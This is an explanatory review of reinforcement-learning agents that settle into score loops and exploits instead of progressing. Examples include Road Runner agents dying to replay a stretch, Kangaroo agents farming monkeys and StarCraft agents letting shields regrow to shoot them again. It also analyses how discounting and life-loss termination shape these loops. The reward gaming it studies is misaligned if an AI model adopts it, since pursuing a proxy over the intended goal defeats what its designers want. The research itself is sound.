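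The agent in the last row of the table was trained with life-loss termination, which gives an agent no incentive to learn to die for a replay. It still scored over 50,000, the highest score there. It most likely did this by staying alive, in which case an agent doesn't need the loop to score far above the human players listed.

The last two rows are not a reliable test of the setting, because the emulator repeated the agent's previous action at random in only one of the two cases. The paper's labels may also be mixed up. For Montezuma's Revenge, the average in the column described as trained without life-loss termination is the one the text gives for training with it.

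The only way to find out how an agent earned its score is to watch it play or log its position and lives. In Road Runner, it would be enough to log where on the road each life ended and where the next began. A replay loop would show up as a cluster of deaths at one point in Level 1, each followed by a jump backwards and a run of points.

### Dying as a shortcut in Montezuma's Revenge

The hero of Montezuma's Revenge has to find his way through a pyramid of 24 rooms. In the first room alone, he climbs ladders, dodges a creature, picks up a key and goes back to open one of two doors. Points are so rare that most agents before 2016 averaged close to zero. Dying to repeat a high-scoring stretch makes little sense because the game has hardly any, although dying still moves the hero.

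Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *First return, then explore*, encountered this with Go-Explore, an algorithm built for games in which rewards are far apart. Go-Explore records the places it has reached, returns to a promising one and explores from there. The simpler version returns by loading a saved state of the game, while the policy-based version uses a neural network that has to get there by playing.

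The agent's task was to reach a certain place, and it learned to give up lives on the way. Some deaths got it past a hazard, and others returned it to the entrance of a room faster than walking. Neither kind earned any points, but lives were useful to the agent only as a way of reaching its destination.

This worked until the agent ran out of spare lives. Suppose a game allows four lives and the agent's route to a distant room includes three of these deaths. It arrives on its last life. If it has only learned to get past the next hazard by dying there, it can go no further, because that death ends the game. Trying again doesn't help, since the agent takes the same route and arrives with one life again. Reaching the room looks like progress on the record, even though the agent no longer has the spare life it needs to continue.

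Ecoffet and colleagues dealt with this by ending the episode at the first death. The agent can then no longer use death to get somewhere, so it has to learn routes it can survive, and it can still continue when it reaches a new room. The drawback is that an accidental death also ends the attempt, even though the game would have let the agent continue.

Bellemare and colleagues had trained A3C on the same game with a bonus for unfamiliar screens, and their result seems to support the opposite conclusion. When the emulator repeated actions at random, the agent averaged 1,127 points if its episodes continued after a death, but only 142.50 if each life counted as a separate episode. They present this finding as anecdotal. Without the random repeats, the paper gives the same average, 273.70, for both settings, which looks more like a copying error than a result.

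If the large gap is real, the difference between the two methods may explain it. The A3C agent had to make its discoveries within a single game, and a death left it deep in the pyramid with more to explore. Go-Explore keeps its discoveries from one game to the next, so it loses much less when an episode ends early. This is a guess, since nobody has compared the two rules within one method under otherwise equal conditions. Bellemare and colleagues point out that losing a life in most games is very different from starting again, which is a reason to expect trouble from treating every life as a separate episode. Dying was useful to Go-Explore because the hero reappeared at the entrance of a distant room rather than back at the beginning.

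## How can an agent collect points for ever without losing a life?

An agent can keep scoring in one place if the points there reappear after it collects them, it can survive the dangers nearby, and nothing in the game forces it to leave. Kangaroo, Bank Heist and some games outside Atari meet these conditions well enough that agents have settled into loops in them. Loops that could go on for ever are rarer than descriptions of them suggest.

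The games already covered show why each condition matters. On Q\*bert's first level, recolouring a cube gives points only once, while another Coily always appears. In Road Runner, new seed keeps appearing, but running left to stay safe eventually takes the bird off Level 1. In Bank Heist, the bonus returns only when the level changes, so the level change must have been part of the loop that Toromanoff and colleagues found.

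The agent doesn't have to be perfectly safe. Suppose each lap of a loop earns p points and carries a chance q of losing a life. An agent with n lives then gets through n/q laps on average. With three lives, 100 points a lap and a 2% risk, that is 150 laps and about 15,000 points. If the game also awards an extra life every L points, each lap earns back p/L of a life, and the average number of laps becomes

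$$N = \frac{n}{q - p/L}$$

The Q\*bert formula applies here too, except that the agent risks death instead of dying for certain. An extra life every 10,000 points would double the 150 laps to 300. If the agent then cut its risk of death below 1% a lap, it would gain lives faster than it lost them, and only a time limit or a run of bad luck would stop it.

### The games on the 2016 list

The closest thing to a catalogue of these loops is a rough classification of games that Bellemare and colleagues published in 2016. They looked for score exploits only in the games they called easy. They divided the hard games into those with frequent rewards, such as Ms. Pac-Man, and those with rare rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

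Q\*bert, Alien and Bank Heist are all in the hard group, so none of them could get the "score exploit" label, although agents later found loops or something close to them in all three. A score exploit also doesn't have to involve a loop. Toromanoff and colleagues' 2019 list of games with loops only partly overlaps with the games labelled as score exploits.

| Game | Score exploit, 2016 list | Loop, 2019 list | What researchers have described |
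|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | Yes | Yes | Stays on the bottom floor hitting monkeys |
| Krull | Yes | Yes | Only that it resembles Bank Heist |
| Tutankham | Yes | Yes | Only that it resembles Bank Heist |
| Road Runner | Yes | No | Dies to repeat part of Level 1 |
| Seaquest | Yes | No | Shoots from the sea bed until it runs out of oxygen |
| Beam Rider | Yes | No | Nothing specific |
| Kung-Fu Master | Yes | No | Nothing specific |
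| Up 'n Down | Yes | No | Nothing specific |
| Bank Heist | No | Yes | Keeps taking the same bonus |
| Elevator Action | No | Yes | Only that it resembles Bank Heist |

The descriptions in the last column come from different agents and different years, so they may not match the behaviour that put a game on either list. Bellemare and colleagues use Kung-Fu Master as their example of a score exploit, but they don't explain what the agent does there.

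### Staying with the monkeys in Kangaroo

The best documented loop that doesn't depend on dying is in Kangaroo. A mother kangaroo starts on the bottom floor and has to climb ladders to the top, where monkeys are holding her joey. Other monkeys come down to punch her and throw coconuts. She scores points by punching monkeys, picking fruit and reaching the joey. According to *OCAtari* (2023), which introduces software for tracking objects on an Atari screen, the player has three lives.

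*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that agents playing Kangaroo tend to stay on the bottom floor and hit monkeys, because this earns more reward in total than climbing to the joey. The monkeys keep coming, the kangaroo can stop them with a punch, and the level doesn't end while the kangaroo stays on that floor.

Toromanoff and colleagues saw similar behaviour five years earlier. Their agent easily collected rewards on the first level but never tried to reach the next one, which they attributed to a lack of exploration. Elsewhere in the paper, they compare its behaviour to collecting the repeated bonus in Bank Heist. That sounds more like collecting fruit than hitting monkeys.

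An agent may also be able to collect the same fruit repeatedly in Kangaroo. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) reproduces a list of Kangaroo skills written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, according to which ringing a bell makes the fruit grow back. A language model's account of an old console game is weak evidence, though *OCAtari* does include a bell among the objects on the screen. If the account is right, an agent could alternate between the bell and the fruit for as long as it avoided the monkeys.

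GPT-4o also wrote reward code to teach these skills, and the code seems to let an agent collect reward in a loop too. It gives 0.5 when a piece of fruit disappears and 0.2 on every step that the kangaroo's position matches the bell's. An agent that managed to stay at the bell for three steps would get 0.6, more than it gets for picking a piece of fruit.

An agent probably can't collect points for ever in Kangaroo. *OCAtari* lists a time display among the objects on the screen, so the game has some kind of clock. If the kangaroo loses a life when the time runs out, an agent can stay downstairs for only three countdowns, plus any that extra lives allow. Agents' scores are also far lower than endless farming would produce. In *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), agents averaged 1,838 points in the ordinary game, less than the 2,344 that a few human players scored.

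### What happens when the monkeys are gone

Delfosse and colleagues also tested where the agents' points come from. Atari's source code isn't public, but researchers can change a game while it runs by overwriting the console memory that stores objects' positions. The team removed the monkeys and deadly coconuts from Kangaroo this way, so the kangaroo could walk safely to her joey.

Their agents used PPO, a common policy-gradient method, and trained for 10 million frames, about 46 hours of play at normal speed.

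| Player | Ordinary game | Without monkeys and coconuts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2,344 ± 1,434 | 12,200 ± 1,555 |
| PPO agents trained on the ordinary game | 1,838 ± 650 | 0 |
| PPO agents trained on the safe version | Not reported | 0 |
| Random actions | Not reported | 0 |

People scored five times as much once the danger was gone. The agents trained on the ordinary game scored nothing, as you would expect if they had learned only to hit monkeys.

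That result could have another cause, because trained agents often play much worse when a game changes slightly. In Pong, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent stand still after returning the ball, which ought to make it easier to beat. The agents' average score fell from 16 to −12.6, apparently because they had learned to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Perhaps removing the monkeys disrupted the Kangaroo agents in a similar way.

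The agents trained on the safe version suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. They had never seen a monkey, so they couldn't have come to rely on monkeys for points, yet they still scored nothing. In 10 million frames of trial and error, they didn't learn to reach the fruit or the joey. The dangers therefore seem to be the only source of points that this kind of agent can easily find, and in the ordinary game they come to the kangaroo, so she doesn't have to climb.

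Some methods don't find even those. When Bellemare and colleagues trained A3C on Kangaroo, it averaged under 50 points, while DQN averaged over 4,000. Adding a bonus for unfamiliar screens raised A3C's average to around 5,000.

### Do newer agents still do this?

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, repeated the memory-editing approach on a larger scale. They tested several kinds of agent, from DQN to a 2025 version of it, trained for 200 million frames. They still name Kangaroo as a game where agents put killing enemies ahead of rescuing the joey.

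About 130 people recruited online each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes and were then tested on the original and on an altered version that was usually simpler. People did better on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games, while the agents mostly did much worse. Even IMPALA, which trains on many copies of a game at once and adapted best among the standard agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

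Most of these tests concern adaptation and don't involve a loop, so they can't show how common loops are today. But they make it hard to argue that the Kangaroo behaviour was limited to early agents and that longer training has since fixed it. The comparison leaves out Agent57, the 2020 system that first beat the usual human baseline on every Atari game. Agent57 explores much more thoroughly, so it might well get upstairs.

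### Invincible, but only for a while

Chrabaszcz and colleagues report that their agent in Alien first goes after an item that makes it temporarily invincible, then heads for the place where enemies keep appearing and collects points by eliminating them as they arrive. But the agent can't tell when the invincibility ends, so it is still standing there when the enemies become dangerous again.

The agent's design may explain the problem. The four grey pictures it sees cover only about a fifth of a second, and its network keeps no memory from one decision to the next, so it can't track how long ago it picked up the item. It could react to the end of the invincibility only if something on the screen showed it, and a change of colour might not be clear in the grey pictures.

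The same researchers found a similar weakness in Seaquest, where the player controls a submarine with a limited supply of oxygen. Most of their runs produced an agent that dives to the bottom and fires left and right, occasionally hitting something. The enemies would keep coming, but the agent doesn't notice that its oxygen is running out, and it dies. The three runs whose scores they tabulate averaged about 2,850, 1,200 and 950 points.

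Chrabaszcz and colleagues call firing from the sea bed an easy-to-reach local optimum. It scores far more than random play, and a small random change to the network is unlikely to make the submarine surface for air at the right moment. So training can settle on a repetitive way of scoring even when the agent can't keep it up for long.

### Endless play and frozen games

Some agents can score forever just by playing well. Toromanoff and colleagues found that the agent never dies in Atlantis and Enduro, so its score depends mostly on how long the researcher lets it play. An agent stopped after 30 minutes scores about six times as much as one stopped after five. Bellemare and colleagues had listed both as easy games without a score exploit. Toromanoff and colleagues also combined two earlier methods, Rainbow and IQN, into an agent that learned to play Asteroids indefinitely in all five of its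 training runs, while Rainbow alone didn't learn to do this in any run.

A log of the score would look much the same in Atlantis as in a loop, because the score keeps rising in both. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know what the player is supposed to do in the game and whether the agent is doing it.

The score can't rise for ever, because the counter has a limited number of digits. In Asterix, Video Pinball and Defender, the score rolls over at a million, and the software reports the drop to the agent as a reward of −1,000,000. Toromanoff and colleagues noticed this when an Asterix agent's results climbed to a million and then jumped between zero and a million. The agent was playing almost perfectly, but better play made the score roll over more often, and each rollover looked like a failure.

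An episode can also go on for ever while the agent earns nothing. When the same team removed the time limit, BattleZone regularly froze, and even 20 hours of random actions neither brought a reward nor ended the game. Yar's Revenge froze less often. The team attributes the freezes to an emulator bug, which they found by chance, and suspects that other games have it too. One freeze can spoil a whole training run, because the agent keeps collecting useless experience. The team introduced its five-minute limit on play without reward to cut these freezes short.

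In both a frozen game and a score loop, the episode never ends and the level never changes. The difference is that an agent could leave the loop at any time, while no policy could do better in the frozen game.

### The same loop in other games

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their makers, many of them from the researchers involved. Several have the same structure as the Atari loops, including the well-known boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon, hitting targets as they reappeared. Dharna and colleagues point out that rewarding items along a route seems a reasonable way to make an agent follow it, but the agent can get stuck in a loop if the items come back.

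In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, the player has to bring an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon back to the surface. Agents do this so rarely that a reward for it alone would give them almost nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore usually train them on the game's score, which goes up for killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels to kill monsters instead of heading down.

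This is close to what happens in Kangaroo, where the distant goal brings reward only when the agent reaches it, while nearby enemies bring reward straight away. In NetHack, the character also gets hungry, so a camping agent has to find food from time to time to keep the loop going.

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, which is based on the war game StarCraft II, a separate agent controls each soldier in a small army. Mikayel Samvelyan and his colleagues wrote the reward themselves, and they rewarded the agents for the damage they did to enemy units' health and shields. The units of one race, the Protoss, regrow their shields. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents stopped finishing these units off when they had the chance, and instead let the shields recover and then shot them down again.

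Suppose an enemy unit has 50 points of shield and 100 of health, and each point of damage earns a reward of 1. Killing it immediately earns 150. Each time the agents let the shield recharge and shoot it down again, they earn another 50, and they can still collect the 100 for its health at the end. Ten extra rounds bring the total to 650. As long as the enemy does little harm in the meantime, a quick kill earns the least reward. In Kangaroo, the points keep coming because new monkeys appear, but here a single enemy is enough if nobody kills it.

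### When the reward isn't the score

An agent can also get stuck on a reward that has nothing to do with points. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that Whidden trained to play Pokémon Red, a long adventure game. To encourage exploration, he rewarded the agent whenever the screen looked different enough from every screen it had seen before. The agent quickly left the first house but then stayed in the starting town, beside animated water and flowers with people walking about. The changing combinations of water, flowers and people kept producing screens that counted as new, and nothing there could hurt the agent.

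*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses Atari agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018. They replaced the game's score with a reward that a second program had learned to estimate. In Private Eye, an agent walked left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and sometimes jumped and missed him. The learned reward apparently gave it credit for nearly catching him, though none of this earned points in the game.

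In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to use a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward was high wherever real reward seemed likely to follow, including at the top of the ladder. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, where it could keep collecting the learned reward. Completing the level would have ended the game and stopped any further reward.

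## When does a loop pay better than finishing the level?

An agent gains more from a loop than from finishing the level when the loop's points come sooner or more reliably. Finishing may earn more points per minute in the long run, but discounting reduces the value of later rewards, and an agent that plays the next stage badly may never collect them.

### The value of going round again

Suppose a loop takes T steps and pays r points at the end of each round. Seen from the start, the first payment is worth rγ^T, where γ is the discount factor. The second comes T steps later and is worth rγ^2T, and so on. If the agent can keep going for ever, the loop's value L is the sum of all these payments. After the first payment the agent faces exactly the same loop again, T steps later, so

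$$L = r\gamma^T + \gamma^T L \quad\Rightarrow\quad L = \frac{r\gamma^T}{1-\gamma^T}$$

*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives the same kind of expression for a loop with a different cost at every step. The expression is the sum of one lap's discounted costs divided by 1 − γ^T.

Steady progress has a value of the same form. If each level takes S steps and pays b points at the end, its value is

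$$P = \frac{b\gamma^S}{1-\gamma^S}$$

This assumes that every level is like the last and that all its points arrive at the end. A level with points along the way would do better than the formula suggests. (The earlier formula for the return doesn't discount the very next reward, which would make L and P both larger by a factor of 1/γ. The comparison between them stays the same.)

In an invented game, repeating a loop earns 1,000 points every 100 steps, and finishing a level earns 5,000 every 400 steps. Without discounting, finishing levels is better because it earns 12.5 points per step, while the loop earns 10.

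| Discount factor | Value of the loop | Value of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 577 | 91 |
| 0.9986 | about 6,650 | about 6,650 |
| 0.999 | about 9,500 | about 10,160 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 400 steps away keeps less than 2% of its value. The loop's first reward alone has a discounted value of 366, four times that of all the levels the agent could ever finish. For finishing levels to match the loop, each level would have to give about 31,600 points instead of 5,000.

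So an agent trained with a discount factor of 0.99 would get a higher discounted return by staying in the loop than by finishing the level. Its undiscounted score, which a researcher might report, would be lower than if it had left the loop.

### How high the discount factor has to be

Schneckenreither (2020), in *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, gives a similar example, adapted from earlier work by Mahadevan. The agent can repeat a five-step "printer loop" that averages 1 point per step or a ten-step "mail loop" that averages 2. Each loop pays only at the end. The mail loop is twice as good in the long run, but an agent with a discount factor below about 0.80 chooses the printer loop. (The text gives the mail loop's reward as 10 points, but the average and the threshold only work if it is 20.)

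A value of 0.80 is very low by the standards of Atari research, so this example may understate how hard the problem is to avoid. The threshold rises the longer the agent has to wait. It was 0.9986 in the invented game, and would be about 0.99986 if every stretch of play there took ten times as long. Schneckenreither cites a result by Schwartz that no discount factor below 1 is high enough for every problem.

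His paper also shows why the average takes over in the end. The discounted value of a policy splits into three parts:

$$V_\gamma = \frac{\rho}{1-\gamma} + \text{bias} + \text{error}$$

Here ρ is the average reward per step. The bias reflects whether the rewards come early or late, and doesn't depend on γ. As γ approaches 1, the error approaches zero and the first term grows without limit.

In the invented game, with a discount factor of 0.999, the first part is 10,000 points for the loop and 12,500 for progress. The wait for the first reward subtracts about 500 points from the loop, roughly half of one reward, and about 2,500 from progress. This leaves progress slightly ahead, at about 10,000 points to 9,500. At a somewhat lower discount factor, the loop is ahead, because progress's larger first part no longer makes up for its longer wait.

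Grand-Clément and Petrik named this threshold the Blackwell discount factor in 2023. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that when γ is at or above it, any policy that is best under discounting is also best as γ approaches 1. The threshold is 0.9986 for the two policies in the invented game. Nobody can calculate it this way for a real Atari game without already knowing how many points the later levels give.

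The same paper considers tasks in which the only reward comes at the end, for a correct result. In these tasks, the policy that remains best as γ approaches 1 reaches the goal in the fewest steps. Discounting therefore makes an agent delay only when there is something to collect or save along the way.

Georgiev and colleagues show that discounting can make the best policy one that never reaches the goal. In their example, a robot stands on a line of six squares, numbered 0 to 5, and has to reach square 5. The penalty for a move is 1 from square 0, 2 from square 1 and so on, so walking from square 0 to the goal adds up to 15. If the robot instead keeps pushing against the wall at square 0, it gets a penalty of 1 per move forever, and the undiscounted total is infinite. With a discount factor of γ, that total is only 1/(1 − γ), which is less than the discounted total for walking to the goal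 whenever γ is below about 0.916.

Georgiev and colleagues suggest averaging the cost per step as an alternative. That would solve the problem in the invented game, where progress has the better average. It wouldn't help in a game where the loop earns more points per step than finishing.

### When finishing ends the game

In the cases so far, a higher discount factor has favoured finishing the level, because another level followed. If finishing ends the game, an agent with a very high discount factor has a reason to delay it.

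Suppose the agent in the invented game can finish the level in 400 steps, which scores 30,000 points once and nothing after that. The loop still gives 1,000 points every 100 steps.

| Discount factor | Value of the loop | Value of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 577 | 539 |
| 0.999 | about 9,500 | about 20,100 |
| 0.9999 | about 99,500 | about 28,800 |

As the discount factor γ rises, the better choice switches from looping to finishing and then back to looping. At 0.99, looping is better because the finish is too far away. At 0.9999, it is better because finishing would give up too many future rounds. The value of finishing can never exceed 30,000, while the value of looping keeps growing with γ. If the game had a time limit, the best policy would be to loop until just before the end and then finish.

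In one Atari game described in *Agent57* (2020), a version of the R2D2 agent learned to clear the game and scored about 30,000 points. Another version could choose between policies with different discount factors. It chose very high ones, which made later rewards count for more and led it to delay the end of the game, and it scored about 140,000. The description doesn't establish that it repeated a fixed cycle.

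### When the agent isn't good enough to go on

Both comparisons assumed that the agent finishes every level it tries. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability s, and that a failed attempt uses up 400 steps but has no other penalty. Progress in the first invented game then earns 12.5 × s points per step. If s is below 0.8, the loop earns more, at 10 points per step, even without discounting.

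Discounting further raises the success rate the agent needs before progress is worth more than the loop. With a discount factor of 0.999, that rate is about 94%. With a factor of 0.99, progress isn't worth more than the loop even if the agent always succeeds.

The bar is higher still if failing ends the game. Say the episode lasts at most 25,000 steps and the loop carries no risk. The loop then earns 250,000 points. An agent that never failed could finish 62 levels and earn 310,000. But if its first failure ends the game, it has to succeed about 99.3% of the time to average more than the loop does. (A loop that costs lives, like the replay loop in Road Runner, would have its own losses to subtract.)

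This makes the agent's skill on the next stage decisive, and the agent can only improve that skill by playing there. If it starts with a 10% success rate and gains one percentage point for every 100 attempts, it would need 7,000 attempts to reach 80%, the point where both options earn the same number of points if future points aren't discounted. Those attempts would earn an average of 1,750 fewer points each than looping for the same time, or about 12 million fewer in total.

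A person might accept that loss as practice, knowing the skill will help later. The return that these agents maximise covers only the rewards that follow an action in the same episode, so it leaves out the benefit of practice. An agent's estimates of those rewards also reflect how well it plays now. It therefore treats each risky attempt at Level 2 as a loss, even if a few thousand of them would make it much better.

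Looping keeps the agent from learning whether finishing the level would score more. If a policy almost never reaches Level 2, changes to how it would play there barely affect its return, so training provides little information about which changes are improvements. Random actions occasionally take the agent to Level 2, but usually not for long enough to learn much.

Schneckenreither describes how an agent can also get stuck in a loop that isn't better, even by the discounted measure. His example is a grid of four squares, where the agent earns 10 points for the one move available on the goal square and a random amount between 0 and 8 for most other moves. The best policy averages 7 points per step, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the true value of every square is around 700. The agent's estimates usually start at zero and rise first for the squares it visits most. Those squares then look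 better than the others, so it visits them even more. It can end up moving back and forth between two squares, and Schneckenreither argues that even a lot of random exploration usually doesn't prevent this.

His example uses a table of values rather than a neural network, and he designed it to resemble business problems where nearly every step brings a reward. The example may apply less to Atari games, where most steps bring none, although rewards do come regularly in a score loop.

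### Is the loop the best policy, or only a local optimum?

Bellemare and colleagues write that score exploits lead to behaviour that is "optimal from an ALE perspective but uninteresting to humans". Saunders and colleagues call the Road Runner loop a local optimum where a human player would never get stuck. Bellemare's description suggests that the agent has found the best way to score, while Saunders's suggests that it has missed a better one.

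A policy is a global optimum if no other policy has a higher expected return, and a local optimum if no small change to its network raises that return. Looping can also be the best choice given the agent's present skill, which means it earns more than moving on as long as the agent plays the next stage as badly as it does now.

All three depend on how you measure the return. In the first invented game, looping is the better policy at a discount factor of 0.99 but worse by plain score. So Bellemare and colleagues and Saunders and colleagues could both be right about the same agent, if one group meant the discounted return and the other meant the score.

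They probably weren't disagreeing, though. The remark about optimal behaviour is one sentence in an appendix, and Bellemare and colleagues don't test whether any other policy scores higher in the eight games they list. They seem to mean that the agent is pursuing the reward ALE supplies, whatever a person might think of the result.

For Road Runner, later scores support Saunders and colleagues. *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) lists scores of 243,026 for Agent57, 399,512 for MEME and 999,999 for its own method. The last figure looks like the limit of a six-digit counter. With three lives, an agent can usefully die only twice to replay part of Level 1. Unless the game gives many extra lives, that isn't enough to reach a million points, so a much better policy than the early loop must exist. The scores don't show what that policy is, and it could include another exploit.

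Some evidence also suggests that the loop was the best choice given the agent's skill. When Saunders and colleagues blocked deaths on Level 1, their agent rarely died there for most of the first 16 million frames of training, and it presumably spent some of that time practising on Level 2. Yet once it found a way of dying that the block missed, its death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no block. Earlier bursts of deaths had coincided with lower reward, which suggests that those were failures rather than a loop. The agent hadn't learned enough about Level 2 by then to make moving on the better option.

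Discounting probably matters less here than skill, because the agent can collect seed within seconds on either level.

Discounting can't explain the bait loop in Q\*bert, because Chrabaszcz and colleagues ranked their networks by total score. Finishing the first round earns 525 points for the pyramid's 21 cubes and a bonus of 3,100, about as much as killing seven Coilys. If the agent can kill eight in the time it takes to finish a round, it scores more by staying in the loop. The researchers don't report how quickly it killed them. But the bait loop can't be the global optimum, because another network in the same study used the blinking pyramid bug to score close to a million points. The best policy in a game may therefore be a different exploit rather than ordinary play.

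The same study reports a clearer local optimum in Enduro, a racing game. Most of the evolved agents keep the car in the middle of the road and accelerate, occasionally hitting a rival and bouncing back. After the longer training, the three runs in the main comparison averaged between 69 and 87 points. DQN averaged 348 in the tests by Bellemare and colleagues, and A3C with a novelty bonus averaged 749. The differences in test conditions are hardly enough to explain such a large gap. Chrabaszcz and colleagues explain the Enduro result the same way they explain why agents fire from the sea bed in Seaquest.

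The explanation based on agents' current skill fits Kangaroo. Agents that trained without any monkeys still didn't reach the joey, so their chance of success by climbing was close to zero. Hitting monkeys is therefore the better choice at any discount factor.

The best evidence that an exploit is optimal comes from agents that apparently could have finished instead. In the StarCraft example, more skill would only have helped the agents collect more from the recovering shields. The R2D2 agent that delayed the end of its game is another example.

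### The measurement that would decide it

To find out whether a loop is only a local optimum, a researcher could measure how much a well-trained agent scores from the start of the next stage. In Road Runner, the researcher could save the game at the start of Level 2 and train a new agent from there until it stops improving. The original agent would then play Level 1 without the loop, the new agent would take over at Level 2, and the researcher would compare their combined score with the looping agent's score from the same starting point.

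A comparison of the loop with another policy should use both the plain score and the discounted return. If the loop does worse on both, it is not a global optimum by either measure. If it has a higher discounted return but a lower score, its advantage comes from discounting. If it does better on both, the claim that it is optimal becomes more plausible, although someone could still find a better policy.

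A test that requires no further training would show whether the loop is the best choice given the agent's present skill. The researcher would start the looping agent at Level 2, with the same number of lives left, and compare its return with what it gets by dying and replaying Level 1.

*On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (2020) reports an experiment close to the first test. A fresh agent started at a point where a trained Rainbow agent had stalled, and it improved the result in 75% of games, with a median gain of 25%. Training the original agent for 400 million frames instead of 200 million brought a median gain of only 3.3%, which the fresh agent matched within 5 million frames.

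The researchers attribute the difference to interference, in which learning about one part of a game damages what the network has learned about another. If that also happens in Road Runner, an agent might play Level 2 badly even after plenty of practice, because the same network has to keep playing Level 1. In that case, more training wouldn't necessarily end the loop, even if an agent that could play both levels well would score more by moving on.

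## Which training settings make an agent find these loops or miss them?

An agent can learn to sacrifice a life for later points only if training keeps counting reward after the death, so the most important setting is whether losing a life ends the episode. How often the agent acts at random, how far ahead it looks and how long a game may last also matter. Researchers have run experiments on most of these settings, but nearly always measured scores without recording whether the agents were looping. Most claims about how a setting affects looping are therefore inferences from how the training methods work.

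### Ending the episode at a lost life

DQN learns by moving its estimate for each action towards a target:

$$y = r + \gamma\,(1-d)\,\max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

r is the reward on this step, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the situation that follows, and the last term is the agent's highest estimate for any action there. d is 1 if the step ends the episode and 0 otherwise. With life-loss termination, d is 1 at every death, so the target excludes everything that happens afterwards.

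In the earlier Road Runner example, this lowers the target for letting the Coyote catch the bird from 11.88 to 0. The target would be 0 however many points the agent could collect in the replay. Running on is still worth 1.98, so the agent learns to do that instead.

Life-loss termination has much less effect on a sacrifice loop, because the agent gets the points as it dies. Suppose a fatal jump earns 500 points on the step when the agent loses the life, and the agent expects 300 more from this life if it stays put. With life-loss termination, jumping is worth 500 and staying put is worth 300. If the episode runs to game over, both options also include the points from the remaining lives, which are about the same either way, so jumping is still worth roughly 200 more. Life-loss termination would remove the incentive only if the game added the points after lowering the life count, because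 they would then belong to the next episode.

For the same reason, *Observe and Look Further* (2018) predicts that ending an episode when the agent loses a life will make agents averse to risk. The agent in that paper trained on complete games instead, because the human demonstrator had kept playing after losing a life. Hester and colleagues' agent had also trained on complete games, so it could have learned the replay loop in Road Runner.

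People who use life-loss termination usually assume that dying is never a good idea. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) defends the setting by arguing that it's hard to imagine a game where the best policy would lose a life. A few months earlier, Saunders and colleagues had described Road Runner agents that lost lives to score more points.

### What happened when researchers compared the two

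In 2015, the DQN researchers introduced the practice of ending a training episode when the agent loses a life, and three successors, C51, Rainbow and IQN, kept it. *Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018) lists these settings. The accompanying software, which Google released for training Atari agents, turns the option off by default. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) also opposes it, as Machado and colleagues do.

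A learned replay loop probably doesn't explain a high Road Runner score from any of these four agents under its published settings, because the agent's training gave the loop no value.

Castro and colleagues also tested the setting, with five training runs for each condition. It changed the scores dramatically for some agents, though less for DQN, and improved them in some of the simpler games. They still left it off, citing Bellemare and colleagues' finding that it hurts performance in other games because the agent can't learn the consequences of losing a life.

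This can be true even though Machado and colleagues observed that agents trained to game over often have trouble learning the significance of a lost life. Life-loss termination quickly teaches an agent that nothing follows a death, which is false but often useful. Training to game over lets the agent learn what does follow, which in Road Runner is another chance at the points on Level 1.

In Seaquest, *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* reports that the agent did significantly better throughout training when losing a life ended the training episode. This may be because running out of oxygen then loses the agent all the points it could have earned afterwards, which gives it a stronger reason to surface.

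*Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) distinguishes two practices that often go by the same name. A researcher can restart the whole game after each death, or let the game continue and only mark the death as an ending in the data the agent learns from. Either way, the replay loop has no value to the agent, but the second practice lets it see more of the game. The researchers compared results with and without this marking on three games and concluded that results from the two settings aren't comparable.

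Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter rules, and its median score fell from 4.20% of the human world record to 2.61%. The new rules no longer ended an episode when the agent lost a life, but they also made the game less predictable and gave the agent all 18 actions, so the drop can't be attributed to any one change.

These experiments measured only scores, so the claim that life-loss termination keeps an agent from learning a replay loop is inferred from the formula, which leaves little doubt that it is true.

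### Counting points after game over

Training can instead keep counting reward after one game ends and the next begins. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) considered this in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, while building an agent for Montezuma's Revenge and other games where points are rare. They rejected it for the game's own points because an agent could find a reward near the start, end the game on purpose, collect the reward again in the next game and continue "in an endless cycle".

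The argument is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a reward of r points lies k steps from the start, and the agent then needs some time to throw away all its lives, so that a full cycle takes T steps. If the return never stops at game over, the cycle is worth

$$C = \frac{r\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma^{T}}$$

Suppose an agent can collect 100 points after 50 steps, and then again every 250 steps by repeating a cycle. With a discount factor of 0.99, collecting the reward once is worth about 61 points and repeating the cycle forever is worth about 66, so the agent gains little from cycling. With a discount factor of 0.999, the figures are 95 and 430. Continuing the game instead of cycling would then be the better choice only if the agent expected it to add at least 335 points, after discounting.

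This is the Road Runner loop on a larger scale, with the whole game in place of a stretch of road. How often the agent can repeat itself depends on where the return stops:

| Where the return stops | What follows a death in the return | Useful deaths in a three-life game |
|---|---|---|
| At each lost life | Nothing | None |
| At game over | Points from the remaining lives | Two |
| Nowhere | Points from the remaining lives and all later games | No limit |

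The table covers deaths that earn nothing themselves. Burda and colleagues give the cycle as a reason for their design, but they don't describe an agent that repeated this cycle.

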